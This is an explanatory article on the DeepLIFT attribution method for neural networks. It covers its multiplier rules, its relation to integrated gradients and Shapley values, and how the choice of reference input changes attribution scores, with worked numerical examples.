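# DeepLIFT's reference input and its handling of max-pooling and gates

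## How DeepLIFT assigns scores

DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures) explains a single prediction of a neural network. It compares the network's output on the input of interest with its output on a second input, the reference, and divides the difference among the input features. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) first described the method in a Stanford University preprint, *Not Just A Black Box*. The standard account is the conference paper by Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, and the preprint now has a note directing readers to that paper.

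DeepLIFT is a feature attribution method. It takes a model and one input, and gives each feature of that input (a pixel, a word, a letter of DNA) a number for its part in the output. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a linear model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years as 1.05 × x₁ + 10 × x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the sums put into two investments. An investor deciding where to put the next dollar should compare the coefficients and choose the second investment. DeepLIFT answers a different kind of question, which is how much of the final capital came from each investment. Here that is the coefficient multiplied by the sum invested. If the investor put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, then $105,000 of the final $115,000 came from the first and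 $10,000 from the second.

*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) points out that the products rest on an unstated assumption. Crediting the first investment with $105,000 compares it with an investment of zero, but some other alternative might be just as plausible. DeepLIFT requires the user to specify the alternative as a reference input.

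### Where gradients mislead

In a deep network, the nearest equivalent to a linear model's coefficient is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when a feature changes by a tiny amount. Backpropagation computes the gradient for all features at once, working from the output back to the input one layer at a time. Multiplying each feature's gradient by the feature's value gives a score called gradient × input, which for a linear model equals the coefficient times the value.

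Shrikumar and colleagues drew two small networks in which this score fails. Both use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), relu(z) = max(0, z), which returns its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise.

The problem in the first network is saturation. Two inputs feed a unit h = relu(1 − i₁ − i₂), and the output is y = 1 − h. The output rises with the sum of the inputs until the sum reaches 1, then stays flat. When both inputs are 1 the output is 1, and when both are 0 it is 0, so the inputs matter. Yet both gradients are zero at i₁ = i₂ = 1, because the sum is 2, which is in the flat region. Switching off one input at a time also fails to show that the inputs matter, because the remaining input keeps the output at 1.

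In a related example from the preprint, two inputs move from 0 to −1, a hidden ReLU drops from 2 to 0 and becomes inactive, and the output drops from 0.5 to 0.1. The gradients at the new input are zero, even though the ReLU's inactivity accounts for the entire drop in output. DeepLIFT assigns one third of the −0.4 change to the first input and two thirds to the second. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) turned this point into a requirement they named sensitivity, which gradients fail. If an input and its reference differ in only one feature and give different outputs, that feature must get a non-zero score.

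The second network is a single ReLU with a bias of −10, y = relu(x − 10). Just below x = 10, the gradient is 0, so gradient × input is also 0. Just above, the gradient is 1, so at x = 10.01 gradient × input assigns 10.01 to x and −10 to the bias. The score for x therefore jumps from 0 to 10.01, while the output rises only from 0 to 0.01.

How often real networks run into these faults depends on the task. Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network on simulated DNA to detect two motifs, short patterns to which regulatory proteins bind. Gradient × input scores rose sharply once a stretch of DNA matched a motif with a log-odds score of about 7, but above that score they barely distinguished stronger matches from weaker ones, much as the threshold example predicts. On handwritten digits, gradient × input performed about as well as integrated gradients, a method defined below that avoids both faults.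 This suggested to the researchers that saturation and thresholds are uncommon in that data.

### Reference, contribution and multiplier

DeepLIFT replaces the tiny change behind a gradient with the whole change from one input to another. The user picks a *reference*, an input that represents some neutral or default state (many authors call it the "baseline"). Running the network on the reference gives every unit in it a reference activation. If a unit has activation t on the explained input and t⁰ on the reference, its *difference-from-reference* is

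Δt = t − t⁰.

Let x₁, …, xₙ be units that together suffice to compute t, with none to spare; the units of one layer will usually do. DeepLIFT gives each of them a *contribution* C(xᵢ→t), the share of Δt that it puts down to Δxᵢ. The contributions must satisfy

C(x₁→t) + … + C(xₙ→t) = Δt,

which Shrikumar and colleagues call *summation-to-delta*. Bias terms are the same in both runs, so they drop out of the differences and never receive credit.

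Summation-to-delta fixes the total and leaves the split open. To calculate a split, DeepLIFT works with *multipliers*. The multiplier from x to t is the contribution per unit of change in x:

m(x→t) = C(x→t) / Δx.

A partial derivative has the same form, a change in output over a change in input, except that its changes are infinitesimal. The resemblance extends to the way multipliers combine. Suppose the inputs xᵢ feed a hidden layer of units yⱼ, which in turn feed an output z. The *chain rule for multipliers* is

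m(xᵢ→z) = Σⱼ m(xᵢ→yⱼ) × m(yⱼ→z).

This definition preserves summation-to-delta. If both sides are multiplied by Δxᵢ and summed over all the inputs, the terms on the right for each hidden unit yⱼ contain the sum of all contributions to yⱼ, which is Δyⱼ. The right side is therefore the sum of Δyⱼ × m(yⱼ→z) over the hidden units, which equals Δz. So if every layer's contributions add up correctly, the contributions of the input features to the final output do too. In practice, the user runs the network forward once on the actual input and once on the reference input, then makes one backward pass.

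### The linear rule and the Rescale rule

All that remains is a multiplier for each kind of layer. Dense and convolutional layers compute weighted sums, y = b + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ. The bias cancels, leaving Δy = Σᵢ wᵢΔxᵢ, and the *linear rule* takes each weight as the multiplier:

m(xᵢ→y) = wᵢ.

The *Rescale rule* covers nonlinearities with one input, y = f(x), such as the ReLU, the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent. With only one input there is nobody to share the credit with, so the contribution of x is all of Δy and

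m(x→y) = Δy / Δx.

When x is very close to its reference value, the division becomes unstable, so DeepLIFT uses the ordinary derivative instead. The 2017 paper also has an alternative called RevealCancel, which handles positive and negative changes separately. For the unit with a bias of −10 and a reference of zero, an input of 10.01 gives a multiplier of 0.01/10.01 and a contribution of 0.01, which is exactly the change in output, so the contribution no longer jumps as the input passes 10.

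The network y = relu(u), where u = x₁ + x₂ − 1, illustrates both rules and is small enough to work through by hand. We explain its output at the input (1, 1), using (0, 0) as the reference.

| Quantity | On the reference | On the input | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| u = x₁ + x₂ − 1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| y = relu(u) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Under the linear rule, the multiplier from each input to u is its weight, 1. Under the Rescale rule, the multiplier from u to y is 1/2 = 0.5. The chain rule multiplies the two, giving 0.5 from each input to y. Each input has changed by 1, so each receives a contribution of 0.5, and the contributions add up to 1, the change in y. Gradient × input would have assigned 1 to each input, for a total of 2, which is twice the change in y, and the remaining −1 would have gone to the bias.

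The saturated network comes out the same way. The sum inside the ReLU goes from 1 to −1 and h goes from 1 to 0, so the ReLU's multiplier is (−1)/(−2) = 0.5. The weights before and after the ReLU are both −1, so the product along each path is 0.5, and each input gets half the credit even though its gradient is zero.

Ancona and colleagues proved that DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule is equivalent to ordinary backpropagation with the derivative of every nonlinearity replaced by the ratio Δy/Δx and the result multiplied by each feature's difference-from-reference. A programmer can therefore implement it by overriding a few gradient functions. They also showed that in a ReLU network with an all-zero reference, DeepLIFT differs from gradient × input only if the network has biases. Without biases, the reference sets every hidden unit to zero, so the ratio equals the derivative and the two methods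 give the same scores.

The user must also choose which output to explain. A classifier often ends in a sigmoid, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. Suppose the sigmoid's input is x₁ + x₂ and both references are zero, so its reference output is 0.5. If x₁ = 100 and x₂ = 0, the output is practically 1 and x₁ gets a score of 0.5. If both inputs are 100, the output is still practically 1, but each input gets 0.25, so the score of x₁ halves even though x₁ has not changed. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore advise explaining the sum that enters the sigmoid, to which x₁ contributes 100 in both cases. When the last layer is a softmax, which turns the scores of several classes into probabilities, they also subtract each feature's average contribution over all classes, because raising every class score equally leaves the probabilities unchanged.

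The chain rule has a price. Sundararajan and colleagues objected that two networks computing the same function can receive different DeepLIFT scores. They blamed the use of finite ratios in place of derivatives. Along a single chain of one-input units the ratios do in fact cancel correctly, and the discrepancy arises only where several inputs meet. For inputs that are zero or positive, here is a pair of the kind they had in mind:

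- Network A computes relu(x₁ − x₂ − 1).
- Network B computes relu(relu(x₁ − 1) − x₂).

Networks A and B output the same value for every such input. Take the input (3, 1) and the reference (0, 0). In network A, the sum inside the ReLU goes from −1 to 1 and the output goes from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is 0.5 and the contributions are 1.5 and −0.5. In network B, the inner ReLU's input goes from −1 to 2 and its output from 0 to 2, which gives a multiplier of 2/3 and a contribution of 2 from x₁. The outer ReLU has a multiplier of 1, so x₂ contributes −1. Each pair adds up to 1, as DeepLIFT requires, but the contributions depend on how the network is wired. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this a serious defect, since training can settle on either wiring by chance. Someone who wants to understand a particular network, including its wiring, may consider it less serious.

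### Integrated gradients

The method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed instead also needs a reference. *Integrated gradients* moves along the straight line from the reference r to the input x, averages each feature's gradient on the way, and multiplies the average by the feature's total change. For a network F, the score of feature i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(r + α(x − r))/∂xᵢ dα,

where α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the input. The scores add up to F(x) − F(r), the same condition as summation-to-delta, which these authors call completeness. Because the formula involves only the function F and its gradients, networks A and B receive identical scores, 1.5 and −0.5.

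For the network in the table, the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) passes through the points (α, α). The gradient is 0 until α reaches 0.5 and 1 afterwards, so its average is 0.5 and each input scores 0.5, the same as with DeepLIFT. The Rescale rule and integrated gradients agree for any single nonlinearity applied to a weighted sum, because Δy/Δu is the average slope along the line. They can differ once layers are stacked, as network B shows. Ancona and colleagues compared the two on several image and text models, measuring how well the summed scores of randomly chosen features matched the change in output when those features were set to zero. DeepLIFT's results were close to those of integrated gradients, except on a text model with gates.

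Software approximates the integral by a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient evaluations usually bring the sum within 5 per cent of the integral, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. DeepLIFT takes much less computation because it needs only a single backward pass.

They also argued from axioms that integrated gradients is the natural choice among methods that accumulate gradients along a path. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. They supply four new sets of axioms that uniquely identify integrated gradients within a class of attribution methods. Anyone who judges DeepLIFT against integrated gradients is relying on one of those sets.

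### Shapley values

The other yardstick comes from cooperative game theory, which deals with how people who have earned something together should divide it. In Chen and colleagues' example, a company's profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee's *Shapley value* is how much profit rises when that employee joins those already present, averaged over every order in which the staff could arrive.

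For a network the employees become features. Let v(S) be the output when the features in a set S have their actual values and all the others have their reference values. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)],

where the sum runs over all n! orders and P is the set of features that come before i in the order. Grouping the orders by P gives an equivalent formula over subsets, in which a set S without feature i has weight |S|! (n − |S| − 1)!/n!. Shapley values, too, add up to the output's difference-from-reference.

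In the network y = relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1) at (1, 1), switching on either input alone leaves the output at 0, and switching on the second raises it to 1. The input switched on second therefore gets all the credit, and averaging over the two orders gives each input a Shapley value of 0.5. The Rescale rule and integrated gradients give the same scores. At (2, 1), where the output is 2, the three methods no longer all agree. Switching on x₁ first raises the output to 1, and x₂ then adds another 1. Switching on x₂ first leaves it at 0, and x₁ then adds 2. The Shapley values are therefore 1.5 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂. The Rescale rule has a multiplier of 2/3 and gives about 1.33 and 0.67, as do integrated gradients.

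Exact Shapley values are infeasible to compute for most networks, because the number of feature subsets doubles with each added feature and even an image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features. Lundberg and Lee (2016) first connected DeepLIFT to Shapley values in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, suggesting it as a very efficient approximation that needs no sampling. The 2017 DeepLIFT paper adopted the idea and presented the method as "a fast approximation" of Shapley values, where "including" a feature means switching it from its reference value to its actual one.

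DeepLIFT's approximation of Shapley values is exact in a fully linear network, where summing the contributions along all paths recovers them, according to *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019). In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) derive the connection between DeepLIFT and Shapley values by letting the reference represent the average input and assuming that the features are independent and the model is linear, but deep networks are useful largely because they are nonlinear. Chen and colleagues class DeepLIFT as a biased estimator without variance, meaning that it returns the same scores every time but those scores can be systematically off. By their account, its bias is larger than that of Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation, a slower method whose running time can grow with the square of the number of features.

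### Max-pooling, gates and what the 2017 paper left open

The two rules cover weighted sums and functions of one input, which is enough for many networks. Two common components fit neither description.

A *max-pooling* layer shrinks the layer below it by keeping only the largest activation in each small window. In an image network, the window might be a square of four neighbouring units. If their activations are 3, 7, 1 and 4, the layer outputs 7. The output indicates that a pattern is present in that part of the image, but not its exact position. The unit with the largest activation may differ between the input being explained and the reference, and it is then unclear which of the two units should get credit for the change in output.

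A *gate* is a unit whose value, usually between 0 and 1, multiplies another signal. For example, a gate at 0.1 reduces a signal of 5 to 0.5. Gates are common in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry a memory forward. In a long short-term memory network (LSTM), three kinds of gate control what enters the memory, what stays in it and what passes on to the rest of the network. When the gate and the signal both differ from their reference values, part of the change in their product comes from the two jointly, and no weight or one-input ratio determines how to divide that part between them.

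The preprint proposed formulas for max-pooling and gates, but the 2017 paper gave no rule for either. Its two main experiments did not require one, because the digit network used convolutions with a larger step instead of pooling, and the DNA network used average pooling. In the paper's conclusion, Shrikumar and colleagues listed three open questions: how to apply DeepLIFT to recurrent networks, how to compute a good reference from the data, and how best to pass importance through "max" operations beyond simply using the gradient.

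## What a reference input stands for

DeepLIFT needs the user to choose a reference input before it can explain anything. *FRInGe* (2026), a paper on integrated gradients, still describes this choice as a "recurring practical challenge".

People mean at least four different things by a reference. Some mean an input with a feature absent, which shows what the network does when a pixel or a measurement is missing. Others mean a neutral input, for which the network favours neither outcome. A reference can also be a specific case to compare against. If a rejected loan applicant asks why the bank accepted a neighbour instead, the neighbour's application is the reference. Finally, it can be a draw from a population, such as a random earlier applicant, and the scores then explain how this applicant differs from the usual ones.

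By analogy with Shapley values, a reference input could stand for the absence of features. But while an employee can be absent from a company by staying at home, a network with ten inputs needs ten numbers to compute anything, so even an "absent" feature must have some value. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, trace much of the trouble with references to this difficulty.

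### Black images, rows of zeros and DNA

The usual candidate for a photograph is an all-black image. Sundararajan and colleagues hold that it signifies the absence of objects, and they report that image networks give it scores near zero, so it also seems to work as a neutral input. But a pixel that is black in both the photograph and the reference has a difference-from-reference of zero, so it cannot receive credit. When Sturmfels and colleagues explained a picture of a killer whale, the black parts of the whale went unmarked. A reference of any other single colour has the same problem with pixels of that colour. Black is also an odd contrast, since people rarely ask why a picture shows a whale rather than darkness, and an all-black image is not typical of a collection of photographs. An all-zero reference suits handwritten digits much better, because zero is the background of every image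 and the reference therefore represents a blank page.

An all-zero reference is often worse for a table of measurements. Sturmfels and colleagues imagine a health model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. A blood sugar level of 0 would be fatal and doesn't mean the measurement is missing. Yet if a patient had that level, an all-zero reference would give blood sugar a score of zero.

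The meaning of zero can also depend on how the data is coded. Chen and colleagues use a linear model with height, weight and gender as features. Gender contributes nothing to a certain man's prediction when men are coded as 0, but it contributes −10 in an equivalent model where men are coded as 1. Nobody has a height and weight of zero, and the model's output on an all-zero row is just its intercept, which need not be neutral. If the analyst first subtracts each feature's mean, zero stands for the average, as Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020) note in *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*. This removes the dependence on coding in a linear model, though no one has the average value for gender.

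DNA has no letter that means "nothing". A network typically receives each position as four numbers, one per letter, so A is (1, 0, 0, 0). Four zeros would represent a position with no letter, which never occurs in a sequence. For their simulated DNA, Shrikumar and colleagues set every position of the reference to the background frequencies of the letters, which were 0.3 each for A and T and 0.2 each for C and G. This reference is a population average, not a possible sequence. They also got sensible results from shuffled copies of the explained sequence, which are samples from the possible sequences with the same letters. Requiring the reference to be neutral barely narrows the choice, because an astronomical number of 200-letter sequences contain neither of the two motifs. The reference is easier to choose when the goal is to explain the difference between two specific sequences. A geneticist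 who compares a mutated sequence with its usual version can use the usual version as the reference, and then only the mutated letters can receive credit.

### Why the rules leave the choice open

Summation-to-delta fixes the total of the contributions once the user has chosen a reference r. But it holds for every r, so it gives no basis for preferring one reference to another. None of the method's other rules selects r either, so the choice needs a premise from outside the method.

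The network y = relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1) from the previous section shows how much this leaves open. Its output at (1, 1) is 1. The Rescale rule explains that output as follows under four references:

| Reference | Output on the reference | Contribution of x₁ | Contribution of x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (−3, 4) | 0 | 4 | −3 | 1 |
| (2, 0) | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

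Every row satisfies summation-to-delta. (In the last row the sum inside the ReLU is the same on both inputs, so DeepLIFT uses the derivative, which is 1.)

Axioms do not determine which reference to use. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) use the name Baseline Shapley for the Shapley values defined earlier. They proved that it is the only method satisfying a certain list of axioms, including that a feature with no effect on the model's output gets zero and that the units of measurement make no difference. But the theorem determines how to divide a difference in output only after a reference has been chosen.

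### Neutral outputs and zeros

Choosing a reference input on which the network's output is neutral can still leave several options. If an output of 0 counts as neutral, the first three references in the table all qualify, but they give x₁ contributions of 0.5, 0 and 4.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference with a score near zero, because the contributions then divide up the output itself, rather than its difference from the reference's output. In an image network, however, someone could make a tiny, carefully designed change to a picture of a microscope that gives it a score of zero for "elephant". If that picture were the reference, traces of it could turn up in the explanation. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore also want the reference to convey "a complete absence of signal". They accept that an image of random noise meets both conditions as well as a black one does, but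 they lean towards black because it may show edges more cleanly.

It is also unclear whether a neutral input should be neutral for people, for the data or for the model. *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (2022) distinguishes these three cases and classes black and random images as uninformative to people. It proposes an input meant to be neutral for the model, chosen to make the network's class probabilities as even as possible.

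An input that looks empty to a person may not be neutral for the model. In *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry* (2018), the reference was a molecule whose features were all zero, and the researchers wanted the network to output 0.5 for it, halfway between the two classes. They had to train the network to do this, so each batch of 99 examples contained 33 real molecules and 66 copies of the empty one, with half of those copies labelled positive and half negative.

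Zero is even harder to justify as the missing premise, as the recoding of gender showed. Izzo and colleagues add that when features record whether something is present, a zero reference always gives absent things a score of zero, even if their absence drove the prediction. When a zero reference does work, some further fact usually explains why. Text networks turn each word into a list of numbers called an embedding, and Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an all-zero embedding as the reference, although it corresponds to no valid input. They reason that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so an all-zero embedding represents complete unimportance. This is an empirical claim about training and may not hold for a particular network.

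### What the methods' authors advise

Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that users ask, "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" They expect the answer to come from knowledge of the subject, and think several references may sometimes work better than one. The notes to their software, kundajelab's *DeepLIFT*, add that, as a rule of thumb, the reference should keep the properties the user does not care about and scramble those the user does. Shuffling a DNA sequence follows this rule because it keeps the number of each letter but destroys the order, which is where the motifs are. Blurring a photograph keeps most of the colour but loses the outlines. The notes also recommend checking that the network's output on the reference is as expected, and warn that "figuring out optimal references is still an open problem".

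On this advice, choosing the reference is part of asking the question, much as it is when someone asks why one thing happened rather than another. Sundararajan and colleagues start from the idea of absence. They argue that when people blame something on a cause, they implicitly compare it with what would have happened without that cause, and that most deep networks have a natural neutral input that can represent the cause's absence.

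A later paper by Mukund Sundararajan and Amir Najmi comes closer to the DeepLIFT advice, suggesting that the reference represent the context in which someone wants an explanation. For example, an applicant who has been refused a loan can get a high school diploma but cannot become younger. If the reference has the same age as the applicant, age receives no credit and the explanation is confined to things the applicant can change. Sundararajan and Najmi admit that this makes users think harder about the reference and its effect on the scores, and that sometimes no choice is compelling. In that case they suggest averaging over references drawn at random from a population. Sturmfels and colleagues wonder whether this has "simply postponed the problem", since the user must now choose the population. A lender could draw references from all applicants or only from the successful ones, and the scores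 would explain how the applicant differs from whichever group was chosen.

### Neutrality and absence made precise

Izzo and colleagues try to replace judgement with a definition of neutrality based on the decision the model informs. Their neutral value, α, is the output at which the decision-maker switches from one choice to the other, such as the risk of default above which a bank refuses a loan. The reference must produce exactly that output.

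Even a single-layer network can output α at infinitely many points if it has more than one continuous input, so a fairness condition narrows the choice. Each feature must sit at the same percentile p of its own distribution, or at 1 − p if its weight is negative. As p goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from its lowest value to its highest, so it must pass α. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are both spread evenly between 0 and 10, the output is x₁ − x₂, and the decision changes at α = 4. The points (4, 0) and (10, 6) both give 4, as does every point on the line between them. The fairness condition sets x₁ = 10p and x₂ = 10(1 − p), so the output is 20p − 10. This equals 4 when p is 0.7, which makes the reference (7, 3).

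The definition usefully ties the scores to a decision that someone has to make, but it depends on two outside assumptions, a threshold and an idea of fairness. It also becomes unwieldy in deeper networks, where the procedure yields many references instead of one and the computation grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers.

Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021) define absence in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*. They break a model's output into patterns, each of which contributes only when every feature in a particular set is present. For example, the pattern for a bird's head needs a forehead, eyes and a beak. By their definition, features are absent when set to the values that trigger the fewest patterns. Finding these values exactly would take too much computation, so they learn approximate ones by penalising patterns that involve only a few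 features.

Ren and colleagues give the example f = (x₁ − 2)(x₂ − 3), with its constant factor set to 1, at the input (3, 4), where the output is 1. With (2, 3) as the reference, the output breaks down into one joint pattern, and each feature has a Shapley value of 0.5. With (1, 1) as the reference, there are four patterns, of sizes 2, −4, −3 and 6, and the Shapley values are −1 and 0. These values add up to the change in output from 2 at (1, 1) to 1 at (3, 4), so they are fine as an account of that change. Ren and colleagues call them incorrect, but that holds only if the simplest breakdown into patterns is the true one, a premise they support by appeal to Occam's razor.

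Ren and colleagues' measurements give some reason to doubt that zeros mean absence. They masked random regions of images and computed the strength of the remaining patterns as a fraction of the original strength, after subtracting the amount found in pure noise. On 20 handwritten digits, masking with zeros gave a ratio of 1.17, so the masked images held more pattern than the originals. On 20 small colour photographs, the ratio was 0.66. The learned values gave 0.22 and 0.12 respectively, but the comparison favours them because they were trained for something close to what the ratio measures. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that people usually cannot determine the correct values for real images.

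### References unlike the training data

Another objection is that a reference may lie far from the training data, where the network's output is extrapolation. In DeepLIFT this affects every layer, because all the reference activations come from running the network on that one input. Summation-to-delta still holds, but the contributions then sum to the difference between the actual output and a reference output that training did little to constrain.

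Methods that evaluate the network between the reference and the input are more exposed to the problem. Sundararajan and Najmi observe that, with a black reference, integrated gradients evaluates darker versions of the photograph, while Baseline Shapley evaluates images that mix black pixels with real ones. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give an example with the function x₁ × x₂ at (1, 1). If x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data, (1, 0) and (0, 1) never occur, but the Shapley calculation needs the function's output at both points, even when the reference is (0, 0).

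Sarpong and Commey use the same function to defend dependence on the reference. With (0, 0) as the reference, integrated gradients gives each feature 0.5. With (1, 0), it gives 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂, because only x₂ differs from the reference. They consider both answers valid, since each answers a different question. In their view, dependence on the reference is a fault only when researchers present their scores as the only correct ones or don't state which reference they used. Ren and colleagues reply instead that networks differ in what they respond to, so a value that looks abnormal to a person need not produce abnormal features inside the network.

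Replying that the reference is part of the question is enough for someone who wants to know how a network's output changes between two given inputs, even if one of them is strange. The reply is less helpful to someone who chose a black image to represent missing information. They need the network's output on black to match what it would predict without information, and ordinary training does not ensure this, as the chemists found with their empty molecule.

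### Hidden references

Users also cannot avoid the problem by picking a method without a reference setting. Gradient × input is one such method, but Shrikumar and colleagues point out that it implicitly uses a reference of zeros, since it multiplies the gradient by x − r with r equal to 0.

Gradient × input implicitly uses a reference of zero, so its scores can depend on the input's units. Suppose a model's output is the temperature in degrees Celsius plus a constant. At 20 °C the gradient is 1, so temperature gets a score of 20. If we rewrite the model to take Fahrenheit, the input becomes 68 and the gradient 5/9, so the score rises to about 37.8. The prediction is the same, but the input is now compared with 0 °F instead of 0 °C. With an explicit reference of 10 °C (50 °F), the gradient times the difference from the reference is 10 in both versions.

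Gradient × input implicitly uses a reference of zero. In their DNA experiment, Shrikumar and colleagues replaced that zero with the letter frequencies that DeepLIFT used, to make the comparison fair. Layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that also passes scores backwards through a network, has the same implicit reference in its original form, because its scores match gradient × input up to a scaling factor. Methods that cover up part of an input have to replace it with something, and the replacement acts as a reference. Plain gradients have no reference, which Shrikumar and colleagues count as a limitation because a gradient describes only what happens very close to a single input.

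### What a study should report

In their July 2026 survey of additive attribution methods, Sarpong and Commey conclude that none of the methods is free of assumptions. They propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use them. One item is the reference, for which researchers should state whether they used zeros, a mean, a blurred image or something else. If they drew references from a distribution, they should also state which distribution and how many references they drew. A separate item covers what it means for a feature to be absent. Other items include the exact output being explained, such as a class score before or after the softmax, and the random seeds and sample sizes behind any sampled result.

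A study using DeepLIFT can satisfy the item on references in one sentence. The 2017 paper already did so for DNA by giving the frequencies of the four letters. But researchers must only disclose their reference, not justify it, so a study could fully satisfy the item with an unrealistic reference, such as a person whose blood sugar is zero.

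## How a different reference changes the scores

A different reference changes each feature's difference-from-reference, and it can change the multipliers that DeepLIFT uses to turn those differences into contribution scores. In a linear model the multipliers are fixed, so only the differences change.

### Linear models

Let y = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, and let r be the reference. The linear rule uses each weight as the multiplier, so the contribution of feature i is

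C(xᵢ→y) = wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ).

A feature that equals its reference value scores zero, however large its weight. For y = 3x₁ + x₂ at the input (2, 4), a reference of (0, 0) gives contributions of 6 and 4, so x₁ ranks first. With (1, 0), the contributions are 3 and 4, so x₂ ranks first. With (2, 0), they are 0 and 4, although x₁ still has three times the weight of x₂.

Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, start from the same formula. They call attribution ill-defined without a reference and stress that this is true of the simplest models as well as deep networks. If the reference is the average input, a feature scores highly only when its difference from the average matters to the prediction.

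Black pixels get no credit under a black reference, in a linear or a deep network, because the factor xᵢ − rᵢ is zero. Such a pixel may still matter a great deal, since brightening it could change the output. If black is coded as 0 and white as 1, a white reference would give the same pixel a contribution of −wᵢ in a linear model, and white pixels would score zero.

In a linear model, unlike in a deep network, changing the reference from r to s adds the same amount, wᵢ(rᵢ − sᵢ), to the score of feature i for every input. Anyone who knows the weights can therefore convert scores from one reference to another without running the model again.

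### One ReLU under several references

The network y = relu(u), with u = x₁ + x₂ − 1, is nonlinear. At the input (1, 1), both u and y are 1. The previous section listed the Rescale rule's scores for this input under several references, and the two effects explain each score.

With (0, 0) as the reference, the multiplier is only 1/2 because the ReLU is flat over the first half of the rise in u. Each input therefore contributes 0.5.

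With (1, 0) as the reference, u starts at 0, the ReLU's threshold. Both u and y rise by 1, so the multiplier is 1. Because x₁ equals its reference value, it contributes 0, and x₂ contributes 1. The output still depends on x₁, and would fall to 0 if x₁ were lowered from 1 to 0.

These two cases also show why the conversion that works for linear models fails here. Suppose we go from (0, 0) to (1, 1) through (1, 0). On the first leg, the output stays at 0 and both contributions are 0. On the second, the contributions are 0 and 1. They add up to 0 and 1 over the two legs, but the direct comparison gave 0.5 and 0.5. The user has to run DeepLIFT again to get the scores under a new reference.

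With (2, 0) as the reference, neither u nor y changes. The ratio of their changes would be 0/0, so the multiplier is the derivative, 1, instead. From the reference to the input, x₁ falls by 1 and x₂ rises by 1, so their contributions are −1 and +1. These add up to 0, which is the change in the output.

The derivative is the natural value to use here. If the reference were (2.1, 0), u and y would both fall by 0.1, and the ordinary ratio would be 1. A multiplier of zero would also satisfy summation-to-delta, but it would hide two real effects that cancel. Shrikumar and colleagues faced a similar choice in the linear rule, which tracks positive and negative changes separately. When the two parts of a unit's change cancel, a multiplier of zero would again satisfy summation-to-delta, but they use a nonzero multiplier so that both parts receive credit.

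The score of x₁ goes from 0.5 to 0 to −1 across these three references, though the input and the network stay the same. According to the notes to kundajelab's software, a negative score means that the feature moved the output below its value on the reference, not that the feature is unimportant. A different reference can reverse the sign.

Some changes of reference don't change the scores. With a reference of (−1, −1), each input has changed by 2 instead of 1, but u rises by 4 while y still rises by 1, so the multiplier drops to 1/4. Each input therefore contributes 0.5, as it did with (0, 0).

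### Black and blurred photographs

The supplement to the 2017 DeepLIFT paper contains one such comparison on photographs. It applies DeepLIFT with two references to a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. According to the notes in the kundajelab repository, the outlines of objects stood out when the reference was a blurred copy of the photograph, but the results were more confusing with a black reference, possibly because the network also responded to colour. In the slides *Understanding Genome Regulation with Interpretable Deep Learning*, under the title "Choice of reference matters!", Shrikumar made the same point using CIFAR-10 scores for the class "ship".

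The comparison tested DeepLIFT itself, but it was visual, and a clearer map is not necessarily more accurate. Blurring barely changes an evenly coloured patch of sky or hull, so the pixels there have differences-from-reference close to zero and can receive little credit. It changes pixels most along edges, so even a network that relied mainly on colour would tend to produce outlines under a blurred reference. The black reference gives every bright pixel a large difference, so the map can show both colour and brightness, which makes it harder to interpret.

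### Shifting the data

As the temperature example showed, recoding the data changes what a reference of zero means. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) tested the effect of such recoding in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLUs to recognise handwritten digits, with pixels coded from 0 for black to 1 for white. They then built a second network for the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so that black became −1 and white became 0.

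The second network needed no training. If m is the constant added to the input, and a first-layer unit has weights w and bias b, the new bias is b − w·m. The sum entering the unit is then

w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b,

just as before. Every later activation is also the same, so the two networks give identical outputs and identical gradients for every image. Both had an accuracy of 98.3 per cent.

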